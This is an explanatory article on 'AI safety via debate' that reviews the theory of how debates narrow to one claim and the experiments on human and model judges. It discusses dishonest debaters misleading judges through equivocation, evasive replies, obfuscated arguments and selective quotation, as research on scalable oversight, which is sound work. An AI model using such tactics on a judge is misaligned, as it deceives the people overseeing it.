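# Can people reliably judge the single claim that an AI debate comes down to?

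## How a debate narrows a dispute to one claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, who decides which of them won, and the verdict serves as the reward in training. If all goes well, the argument narrows until the judge has only one small claim left to decide. Computer scientists have since proved theorems about which questions such debates can settle. These theorems assume that the judge decides the last claim correctly, but whether people actually do so is an empirical question.

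### The debate game

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of their outputs. This works as long as the rater can tell good outputs from bad ones. Someone who could never steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still see whether it did one. But an answer to a hard question may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice, and even a flaw that people could notice may take too much work to find. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so every passage matters, but it would be too expensive to have an expert read a whole contract carefully to produce one training label.

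In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. Neither debater has to defend a false answer, and both may give the same one, but experiments and proofs usually assign the correct answer to an honest debater and an incorrect one to a dishonest debater. The method depends on it being harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that whether it is true in any given setting is an empirical question.

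"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches, summer temperatures or the merits of Hawaii. They follow a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons it for another loses.

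The debate ends when one side resigns because it sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because the judge may be overlooking something. After two statements, for example, the judge may have thought Bali was obviously right, having forgotten about the passport. The judge may still be wrong when the debate ends. If the judge holds a false belief that no short statement can shift, the debate will end on that belief.

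### One path through the argument tree

Behind any such exchange lies an argument tree: a main claim split into sub-claims, which the debaters could split again until nothing is left to split. The claims at the bottom are leaf claims, which the judge decides directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a case from software. One AI system has written a large change to a program and a second acts as reviewer. Part of the tree might look like this (Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe only the disputed path; the neighbouring branches are illustrative):

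- The change is correct.
  - It leaves the rest of the program working.
  - A certain function returns the right value on a certain input.
    - The steps before the library call are right.
    - The library function behaves as the coder claims.
      - The library's documentation describes that behaviour.
      - **The production system runs the version that the documentation describes.**

The reviewer says that the function returns a wrong value. The coder traces the function line by line to show that it doesn't. The reviewer then disputes one line of the trace, a call to a library function, and the coder cites the documentation. The reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version of the library. The judge can now look up the version number and name the winner without understanding the change, or even reading most of it.

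The saving grows quickly with the size of the tree. If every claim splits into three and the tree is ten levels deep, there are 59,049 leaf claims, and a debate reaches only one of them.

Judging one leaf claim can settle the whole debate. Suppose the main claim is false and that, whenever a debater splits a claim, the claim follows from its sub-claims. Then at least one sub-claim must be false. The honest debater picks it, the dishonest debater has to split it, and at least one of the new sub-claims must also be false. This repeats until the dishonest debater is defending a false leaf claim. If the main claim is instead true and the honest debater splits it truthfully, every leaf claim is true and the opponent has no false claim to attack. When the main claim is false, the honest debater must be able to tell which sub-claim is false. That isn't possible with obfuscated arguments, in which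 both debaters know a flaw exists but neither can locate it. Both cases require a judge who gets the leaf right.

### Halving a computation

The clearest version of this narrowing is a protocol that halves the dispute each round. Irving and colleagues explain it with counting the primes below a very large number, but a smaller range works the same way. There are six primes from 0 to 15, but Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many of her seven are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

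| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split into halves | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | none | 0 |

Halving the range four times takes the debate from "there are seven primes up to 15" to "15 is prime". The judge has to check a few additions along the way and one number at the end. If the range contained a billion numbers, thirty halvings would be enough. Alice had to place a false prime somewhere in the range, though she could have chosen a different number.

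The same method works for any step-by-step computation. The 2018 theorems allowed the debaters unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Doubly-efficient debate, from a 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, drops that assumption for the honest debater, who must be able to win with about as much work as solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited power. The judge must do far less work than either debater.

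In the basic protocol, debater A claims that a program outputs "yes" after T steps, and debater B denies it. A gives the program's complete state, including its memory, at the halfway point. B says whether the error is in the first half or the second. A then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they continue in this way. After about log2(T) rounds (20 for a million steps), they disagree about a single step. The judge checks that the states A listed are valid and that the state after the disputed step follows from the state before it.

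An honest A needs to run the program only once to know every midpoint. An honest B can rerun the disputed stretch to see which half went wrong, and because each stretch is half as long as the last, B's total work stays proportional to T. The judge consults human judgment a fixed number of times, however long the computation was. But the judge has to look over every state A named, which is a lot of reading for a program with a large memory.

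### Twenty-three bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the debaters' messages together, to decide every case correctly.

The upper bound comes from a simple game. The problem is written as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or points to one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, the value Alice gave for it, and the values of its two inputs, then checks them against the rule for that kind of gate. Identifying one of *size* gates takes log2(size) bits, and the three values take one bit each, so the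 judge reads at most log2(size) + 3 bits.

For a circuit of 2^20 gates, a little over a million, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Twenty of these are the address of the disputed gate, so doubling the circuit adds only one bit. If Bob points to an AND gate for which Alice wrote 1 but recorded the inputs as 1 and 0, the judge can rule against her without checking anything else.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that any problem debate can settle with a judge of modest computing power has a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This is close to the minimum, since a judge needs at least log2(n) bits for any problem whose answer depends on all n bits of the input.

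They call the pointing move "cross-examination". Below, the word always means questioning a reset copy of a debater, which has not seen the later moves and so cannot adapt its answers to them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined it roughly this way in 2023, as questioning independent copies that cannot communicate, and noted that deleting the earlier messages from a language model's context is enough to do this.

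The 23 bits measure how much the judge reads, not how hard it is to judge. Seeing that 1 AND 0 is not 1 takes no judgment. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper lists two open problems: what happens when debaters have limited computing power, and what happens when some steps are questions of human value. In the 2023 model, a step can be a question to a person, and the judge then has to read the whole question and answer it.

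### The human oracle

That model represents the person as an oracle, a function that takes a question written as a string of bits and returns yes or no. The theorems place no conditions on how the oracle reaches its answers. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as this kind of black box.

The oracle's answers define the correct result of a debate. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023), an AI system reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Under one instruction, it must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and the oracle decides whether a study has one. The "correct" result of the review is the one reached when the oracle answers every such question. So the theorem shows that a short debate reaches the verdict that exhaustive human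 checking would have reached. If the people doing that checking would have accepted a bad study, then an honest debater, in the theorem's sense, accepts it too. During training, the debaters consult the oracle by predicting what a human would say.

The model allows for disagreement among human raters. In the version with a random oracle, debater A states the probability, say 3/4, that a human rater would call the study flawed. If B objects, several raters answer the question, and A wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 3/4. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) restates this model. After an objection, the judge settles the disputed claim with the oracle's help, and the debater whose position is correct wins. Polling several raters accounts for random disagreement but not for a mistake that most of them share, which the protocol would record as the accurate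 answer. The 2023 paper acknowledges that human judgment is fallible and leaves open what happens when the oracle is wrong on some of the questions, a problem that later protocols for fallible judges address.

### Is it true, or does it follow?

The judge's last decision in a debate can be about whether a leaf claim is true or whether a *decomposition step* is valid. A decomposition step is valid if the claim follows when its listed sub-claims have the truth values stated for them.

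In the prime-counting game, "15 is prime" is a leaf claim, and "there are three primes from 8 to 15 if there is one in the lower half and two in the upper" is a decomposition step. Alice can cheat at either. She could report correct counts for both halves but add them up wrong, and Bob would then find no false count in either half. This hardly matters in arithmetic, because the judge can add. In the circuit game, the judge checks only steps, taking a gate's inputs as Alice wrote them and checking whether the gate's value follows.

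Irving and colleagues give a harder case. Two debaters dispute a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied, and narrow the dispute to four statements: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor; forgetful functors are unique; left adjoints are unique; therefore the free functor is unique. Both debaters accept the first three, and Alice denies the fourth. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the fourth statement follows from the others, and can rule against Alice. The judge has checked only that inference and can't assess whether left adjoints are unique. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

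In the theory, the decomposition steps are usually agreed on beforehand. Li and colleagues use a "one-step aggregator", a simple rule fixed at the outset that computes the answer to a question from the answers to its sub-questions. In their running example, an AI system doing social science claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified, and the rule is that the claim holds if a majority of the published papers in the area support it. The leaf claims, which are not split further, then have the form "this paper is correct and supports the assumption", and a person judges one of them. Li and colleagues also require that people can easily verify that the rule gives right answers whenever it accepts a way of splitting a claim. The rule may reject splits that are correct but hard to verify.

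That requirement is hard to meet outside mathematics. A person might assess every paper perfectly and still be wrong to accept majority rule, because one decisive experiment can outweigh many older papers that were each sound as far as they went. Once the judge accepts a bad step, a false main claim can rest on sub-claims that are all true. Judging those sub-claims correctly won't fix the error, and the honest debater has no false sub-claim to attack. The debater can only dispute the step itself, which asks the judge to assess an inference when the judge may have been chosen for knowing the facts.

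## What judges have actually been asked to decide

Few experiments have asked a judge to decide only the leaf claim, the single claim that a debate comes down to. In most debates researchers have run, the judge read the whole exchange and then answered the original question. Most published accuracy figures therefore don't measure how often people misjudge the leaf claim, which is the error rate that debate's guarantees depend on.

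### One pixel at a time

In 2018 language models couldn't argue well enough to be worth judging, so Irving and colleagues started with images. The debaters also needed an advantage over the judge, but AI systems were mostly weaker than people at the time, so the researchers let the debaters see something the judge couldn't. Most later experiments have done the same.

"AI safety via debate" first used a neural network as the judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, and each claimed it was a particular digit. They then took turns revealing one pixel of the pen stroke until four or six were visible. The judge had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It saw only the revealed pixels, and the debater whose digit it rated higher won. Nobody argued in words, and the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel. They could only choose which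 pixels to show. A search program with full access to the judge made those choices, trying 10,000 continuations before each move.

The network named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 48.2% when given four. In debates, the honest side won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the network chose among ten digits when given random pixels but between only two in a debate. On the other hand, the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one of them to work. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest side won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

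Most of the successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels from the digit's stroke, so an honest debater couldn't refute an 8 by revealing a black pixel where the 8's stroke should run. The network never had to decide a dispute over a single pixel, because it classified the digit from all the revealed pixels together.

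"AI safety via debate" also describes a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. Each debater could talk to the judge, draw rectangles on the photograph, and reveal one pixel per debate. The judge saw the rectangles on a blank background. In the paper's example, Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to defend "dog", says it's a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. Often neither debater needs to reveal a pixel, because if Alice states a colour that Bob knows is wrong, he can win by revealing that pixel, and if he stays quiet, he is in effect agreeing with her.

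This game narrows a dispute as the theory describes, but Irving and colleagues played it only informally and give no win rates. They found it "extremely difficult to lie" once the players knew what they were doing. The judge also had to accept that grass would look different from an eye, which a single pixel can't establish.

### An iceberg in a tub

OpenAI's 2019 debates followed the theory most closely on a hard subject, with people as both debaters and judges. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the setup. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a careful grasp of physics but little mathematics. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. Both debaters understood the problem well, but the judges found it confusing.

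At first the debaters wrote free text. This didn't work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate, because the dishonest debater could avoid answering. In one exchange about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after the ice melted if its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what varying density meant and asked a question back. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with.

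The team therefore made the debaters narrow the dispute. In each round, each debater supported their position with two to four claims, totalling at most 250 characters. Each could then object to one of the other's claims or to the way the claims fitted together. The other debater either conceded the objection or challenged it. The next round was about one of the challenged objections, which the team let the dishonest debater choose to make the test harder. The debate ended when no challenged objections remained or the rounds ran out, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

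Take the iceberg again. It has a large air bubble inside it and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the tub overflows:

- The water spills over.
  - Once the air has escaped, the iceberg sits lower in the water.
  - Its displacement, meaning the amount of water it pushes aside, increases.
  - Decomposition step: if its displacement increases, the water spills over.

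The water level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, and air weighs almost nothing, so losing the air makes almost no difference. The ice sinks lower, but the extra ice under water only replaces the air that used to be below the waterline.

The judge's task depends on what "its displacement" refers to. If it means the displacement of the ice alone, both sub-claims are true and the honest debater has to attack the decomposition step. If it means the displacement of the ice and the air together, the step is valid but the displacement hasn't increased, so the honest debater attacks the second sub-claim. The dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings, and the team introduced cross-examination to prevent this. Under either meaning, the judge needs some physics. A judge who has never heard of Archimedes' principle couldn't decide immediately, so the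 debaters would have to break the question down further.

The team gave the judge a single document containing the whole debate, not just the last claim, and told the judge to concentrate on the final round but read back where necessary to understand its terms. They also told the judge to assume that exactly one debater was honest and that any conceded objection was probably a good one. The judge then decided whether the claim was more accurate and helpful with the objection than without it.

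Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* describes later versions of the rules. Debaters gave answers to questions rather than bare claims, because it is often unclear whether a bare claim, such as "The King of France is bald", counts as true. Every round also included the question of which answer was better, given the questions and answers in that round. This let the honest debater make the decomposition step itself the subject of the next round if the dishonest debater's claims were all true but misleading when taken together.

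Barnes and Christiano also drew up partial argument trees for honest answers. Two of the trees had around 30 questions each with less than half of the tree filled in. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they call "probably unreasonable". In a tree about three icebergs, they thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on one of the questions, because they hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages could support the answer.

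Probabilities also made it harder to say who had won. Suppose the right probability for a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. Such a claim will turn out true 98 times in 100, and whenever it does, the dishonest debater will look slightly more accurate. The team therefore stopped naming a winner and scored the debaters on how accurate their probabilities were.

Workers recruited online had given poor verdicts, at least partly because they weren't paying attention or reasoned badly. The team then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The target, which people sometimes mistake for a result, was for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time while spending at most ten minutes on each debate.

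### Quotations from a story the judge can't read

Later experiments mostly replaced the tree with reading comprehension. The debaters have a story that the judge can't see or can only glance at. The questions usually come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Many of the texts are little-known science fiction, so judges can rarely guess the answer from what they already know.

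Parrish and colleagues ran debates of this kind in 2022, with one or two turns each. Judges had only 90 seconds to read the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the debates did not make these judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges may have learned more from skimming the story than from the debaters' snippets, and so paid little attention to the arguments. The debaters also had little reason to be careful, since each debate allowed at most one rebuttal.

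Michael and colleagues did not let the judge see any of the story except what the debaters quoted. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. Each debater could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Their website highlighted verbatim quotations, so the judge knew they were genuine. After every round, the judge could ask questions and had to state how likely each of the two answers was, then either stop or accept a small penalty for another round. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story.

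The questions were chosen to be hard. Most readers with 45 seconds to look at the story had got them wrong, and every reader with unlimited time had got them right. Questions that needed only a sentence or two of context were left out, because one quotation might have settled them. This suited a test of whether debate helps with difficult material, but it removed the questions on which a judge could have looked up the answer.

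Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates. Michael and colleagues also ran 96 *consultancies*, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges were right in 74% of these. When consultants argued for the wrong answer, they deceived judges 40% of the time. The gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy is statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.04), and the comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the consultancies began months after the debates and the mix of participants changed. Some questions had arguable answers, so even a perfect judge would probably have scored only about 92.5%.

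When GPT-4, a model from 2023, replaced the experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater and quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did. Of the text it quoted, 35% had already appeared in the same debate.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same kind of hidden story, mainly with language models as debaters. A quotation tool again confirmed that quoted passages were in the text. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 60% without help from the debaters. Language model judges reached 76% with debate and 48% without it.

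By design, the judge in all these experiments answered the original question after reading everything the debaters had written. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the same approach in its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, in which the debate is one continuous dialogue with no explicit tree and the judge evaluates the entire argument. Michael and colleagues also recommend that judges base their decisions on the whole transcript.

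### Why the judges got it wrong

Michael and colleagues reviewed every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and noted the reasons, often several for the same debate. There were only about 24 such debates, so each percentage below represents a small number of cases.

The website's check on quotations worked, since none of the reasons on the list is a made-up quotation. Only some of the remaining errors were about what a quotation shows. The most common problem, in 46% of the lost debates, was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story, so the judge had no chance to misread it. In 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other, and in 8% the judge stopped immediately after changing sides. In 21% the debaters didn't respond to each other properly, and in 13% the question itself was faulty.

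Other errors are closer to misreading. In 38% of the lost debates, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, which can happen even when the judge understands every quotation in the argument. In 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition of the judge's. Only two items on the list clearly concern the meaning of the text: questions that depended on slight differences in meaning (8%) and questions whose answers required a large inference beyond what is stated in the story (4%).

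A genuine quotation can mislead when no opponent is there to quote the passage that contradicts it. Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, but their judges still did worse. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

Debaters, by contrast, often needed less evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when the opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't. If so, judges were partly judging whether the other debater would have objected, which is more about the debaters than about the story. They also had to think about the question's writer, because their task was to pick the answer that the writer had marked as correct.

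### Accuracy at what?

The experiments compare as follows:

| Debates | Judge | What the judge saw | Did the dispute narrow to one claim? | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (2018) | Neural network | Four or six pixels | No | 85.2% or 88.9% |
| Cat or dog (2018) | People | The arguments and at most two pixels | Yes | Not counted |
| Physics puzzles (2019) | People | The last round, with earlier rounds for context | Yes | Target of over 90% |
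| Stories, one or two turns (2022) | People | The arguments, and the story for 90 seconds | No | No significant gain from debate |
| Stories, open-ended (2023) | People | The whole transcript, with quotations | No | 84% |
| Stories, mainly AI debaters (2024) | People and language models | The whole transcript, with quotations | No | 88% and 76% |

The two sets of debates that narrowed to one claim produced no accuracy figures. All the figures come from judges who saw everything, so none of them is a leaf error rate, which is the share of leaf claims from a stated set that a judge gets wrong.

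The share of debates that judges get wrong doesn't show how often they misjudge the single claim a debate comes down to (the leaf error rate). A judge might misread one quotation and still choose the right answer because of the others, or understand every quotation and choose the wrong answer because the decisive passage never came up. The story judges were wrong in 16% of debates, but they might have misjudged single claims more or less often than that.

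### Four kinds of last decision

What the judge has to do at the end of a debate varies a good deal.

The easiest task is to look something up. In the cat-and-dog game, the judge sees the colour of the revealed pixel and needs no knowledge of animals or photography. But the judge must be able to trust the source. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Highlighted quotations solve this problem for stories, but they confirm only the wording.

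Some disputes come down to an inference. One of OpenAI's physics debates was about whether water squirts farther out of one pipe than another. Barnes, who played both sides, had an argument that without friction it couldn't, because if it did, someone could use the difference to build a perpetual motion machine. A judge who accepts that such machines are impossible has to see why unequal jets would make one possible, but doesn't have to understand water pressure in pipes.

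Checking a decomposition step also requires inference, and it is harder because a debater has chosen the premises. In the iceberg debate, the judge may have to decide whether the water spills over, given that more ice is now below the waterline. The premises are all true, but to see that the conclusion doesn't follow, the judge has to think of the air that used to be below the waterline, which the premises leave out.

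Finally, the judge may have to weigh evidence that doesn't settle the matter. The leaves in Barnes and Christiano's trees were like this, with one debater putting the probability of a claim at almost 100% and the other at 96%. Here the judge has to be well calibrated, meaning that they are right about 96% of the time when they are 96% confident. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an overview talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes calibration good enough to avoid serious mistakes as a goal of the whole method. The judges in the 2023 story debates were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident. They were judging whole debates, but if people are as overconfident about single claims, they will struggle to tell a 96% leaf from a certain one.

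## What is lost when a claim is judged apart from its argument

Debate saves the judge work only if the judge can decide a leaf claim without studying the whole argument above it. OpenAI's physics judges could read the earlier rounds, and the judges of the story debates read the whole debate. A judge who sees only the leaf claim needs it to be *self-contained*, meaning that its text and anything attached to it are enough to work out what it means and whether it is true.

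In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans take a strict view of what makes part of a problem self-contained. If a hard physics problem is divided into such parts, someone who has never seen the problem should be able to solve each part without even knowing that it is about physics.

### Four things a claim can lose

In the software debate from the first section, the leaf claim was "The production system runs the version that the documentation describes." Suppose an engineer elsewhere in the company receives only this sentence.

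The engineer has to find out which production system, library and documentation the claim refers to, because the argument named them only in earlier steps.

A definition may be missing too. The debaters may have agreed three rounds earlier that "production system" covers only the servers that handle payments. The sentence makes sense without that definition, so the engineer has no reason to suspect there is one and may check the wrong servers.

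Some arguments also rely on temporary assumptions. Suppose a debater wants to show that 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 aren't the only primes. The debater assumes that they are, multiplies them together and adds 1, which gives 30,031. Dividing 30,031 by any of the six leaves a remainder of 1, so under the assumption no prime divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so the assumption must be false. The argument is sound, but a judge who receives only the claim "no prime divides 30,031" will rightly call it false, because 30,031 is 59 × 509.

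How exact a claim has to be depends on the claim it supports. Most people would say that documentation for version 4.2 and a server running 4.2.1 are on the same version, but for this debate they aren't if the disputed function changed between the two. In Goldhaber and Evans's trials, the players' answer to one mathematical puzzle was off by 0.00000001, and the puzzle still counted as unsolved.

Readers often can't tell from a claim alone that it depends on a definition, assumption or standard of precision from the argument. When the claim contains a pronoun or a phrase like "the system", they can at least see that something is missing.

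### Three correct answers and a false conclusion

Imagine a trial in which 200 people receive a drug. Half of them stop taking it early. Of the 100 who finish the course, 80 recover, and nobody else does. A dishonest debater claims that the drug did twice as well:

- 160 patients recovered.
  - The trial had 200 patients.
  - 80% of patients recovered.
  - Decomposition step: if there were 200 patients and 80% recovered, 160 recovered.

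Three people each check one piece of the argument. The first counts 200 names on the enrolment list and answers "true". The second has a results table that lists 100 patients and 80 recoveries, and also answers "true". The third works out 80% of 200 and finds the step valid. All three answered reasonably, but the conclusion is off by a factor of two.

In one branch, "patients" means everyone who received the drug, and in the other it means everyone who finished the course. If the debater had used either meaning in both branches, one of the sub-claims would have been false, since only 40% of patients recovered under the wider meaning and there were only 100 patients under the narrower one. More careful checkers wouldn't have helped, because these three already have a leaf error rate of zero when graded against the documents in front of them.

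Barnes and colleagues repeatedly encountered this kind of equivocation in the physics debates, including the switch between two meanings of the iceberg's displacement. When a phrase has only two meanings, the honest debater can ask which one applies, but a phrase that looks plain often has more than two.

"The displacement due to the iceberg" leaves open whether the air bubble counts, and it could mean either the volume of ice below the waterline or the displacement that the iceberg's weight causes. Weight could mean mass times gravity or the net downward force, which is slightly smaller because air buoys the iceberg up. The displaced fluid could include air as well as water. Any of these choices can decide whether a statement is correct, and a debater with 250 characters can't specify them all. The judge can't rule against whoever is ambiguous, because the honest debater will be ambiguous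 too.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split reasoning among many people, tested this kind of isolated judging directly in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Its staff acted as experts on film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a tree of sub-claims and quotations from the review to support the claim, whether or not it was true. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

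Participants judged the steps separately. Some saw the main claim and its sub-claims and said how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw one sub-claim and the quotations for and against it. The procedure accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Each tree came in three versions: the bare claim (depth 0), the claim with quotations (depth 1), and the claim with sub-claims and quotations (depth 2). The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average. At least four people judged every step, and the experiment produced 2,722 judgments.

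People who saw only the claim could not tell whether it was true, and their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike. The step-by-step verdicts agreed with those of experts who had read the whole review for 65% of trees at depth 1 and 69% at depth 2. Rejecting every claim would have agreed with the experts about 51% of the time. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for combining people's answers after seeing the data. The best rule at depth 2 was to reject a tree if almost anyone gave any step less than a 23% chance of being true. When Ought instead required a median answer of 75%, agreement fell to 55%. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards "true" even for most false claims.

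To find out what went wrong, Ought picked a rule between these extremes and read the trees where the rule gave the wrong answer. The rule had accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant adults who behave immaturely, and other passages make this clear, for instance by mentioning that one of them is a college graduate. If *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text, Ought puts such cases like this:

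P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The claim seems fairly likely from the quotation but very unlikely from the full review. A review might be 5,000 characters long, with the relevant hints scattered through it, and the opposing expert could quote only 200 characters. Sometimes a 300-character quotation would have been enough, but in other cases no single passage would have been.

People misjudged some true claims in a similar way. A critic can spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without calling it that, and no short quotation conveys their combined effect. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 false rejections.

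Isolation doesn't explain all of the errors. In 8 of the 9 false acceptances, judges missed that part of the claim had no evidence. In one tree, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges had the claim and the sub-claims side by side and could have spotted the gap. The opposing expert saw it but couldn't point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation shows that something is absent. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees also contributed to 8 of the 12 false rejections.

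The experiment compared participants who saw one step with experts who had read the review. Nobody judged a whole tree without having read the review, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a step in isolation from the effect of not having read the review. The isolation was also imperfect, because many participants judged several steps of the same tree, and Ought relied on them to say when this had influenced them.

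### Ten minutes per programmer

The relay trials that Goldhaber and Evans describe gave people plenty of context and very little time to take it in. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to work on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually need a computer program to solve. Each player had ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The work formed a chain rather than a tree, so it had no depth in Ought's sense. The website checked the final answers automatically.

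A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for one of these problems. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, in 48 hours of combined work. This is not a fair comparison, since 15 of the 40 chains never got beyond five people, and Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the volunteers with people working alone.

The longest chain had 41 players. One line of its code wrongly set the first digit of a number to "false", and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Everyone who played after the mistake was made had the complete program, but they didn't have time to understand the problem and the program well enough to see that the line was wrong.

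In a comment on the report, one participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step. On a few problems, reading took the whole ten minutes. The turns that went well began with a self-contained job that an earlier player had defined, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. The participant noted that finding a bug often isn't self-contained, because it requires understanding both the problem and the code. A debate judge's task is more like finding a bug. The opponent will at least point to the faulty step, but the judge still has to know what that step was supposed to do in the argument.

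### How often a sentence can stand alone

Fact-checking research has measured these losses. Software that checks language models' output often splits a text into *atomic claims*, each stating a single fact, and compares each claim with source documents. This splitting causes the same losses as in a debate. But the checker is usually another model, so these studies are better evidence of what a claim loses than of how a person would judge it.

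Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, defined what it takes to repair a sentence that someone has lifted out of a text. The rewritten sentence has to meet two conditions:

1. A reader can interpret it without any context.
2. On its own, it has the same truth conditions as the original had in its context.

A rewrite that has to preserve only a sentence's truth conditions can lose what the sentence implies. Suppose Susan asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup, and Jon replies that their best result so far was reaching the 2018 final. A valid rewrite of Jon's reply names Croatia and the World Cup, but it doesn't have to preserve the implied answer, "no". In a debate, a debater may make a claim solely for what it implies in context.

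Choi and colleagues asked annotators to apply this definition to sentences from Wikipedia. Of 11,290 sentences, the annotators judged that 31% could stand alone, 60% needed editing, and 9% couldn't be fixed with small edits. In a second set of 1,945 sentences, the figures were 21%, 67% and 12%. One of the sentences that small edits couldn't fix came from an article about temperature and began "The metals' ratios are even greater". The previous sentence had explained the ratio in terms of the energy needed to melt ice.

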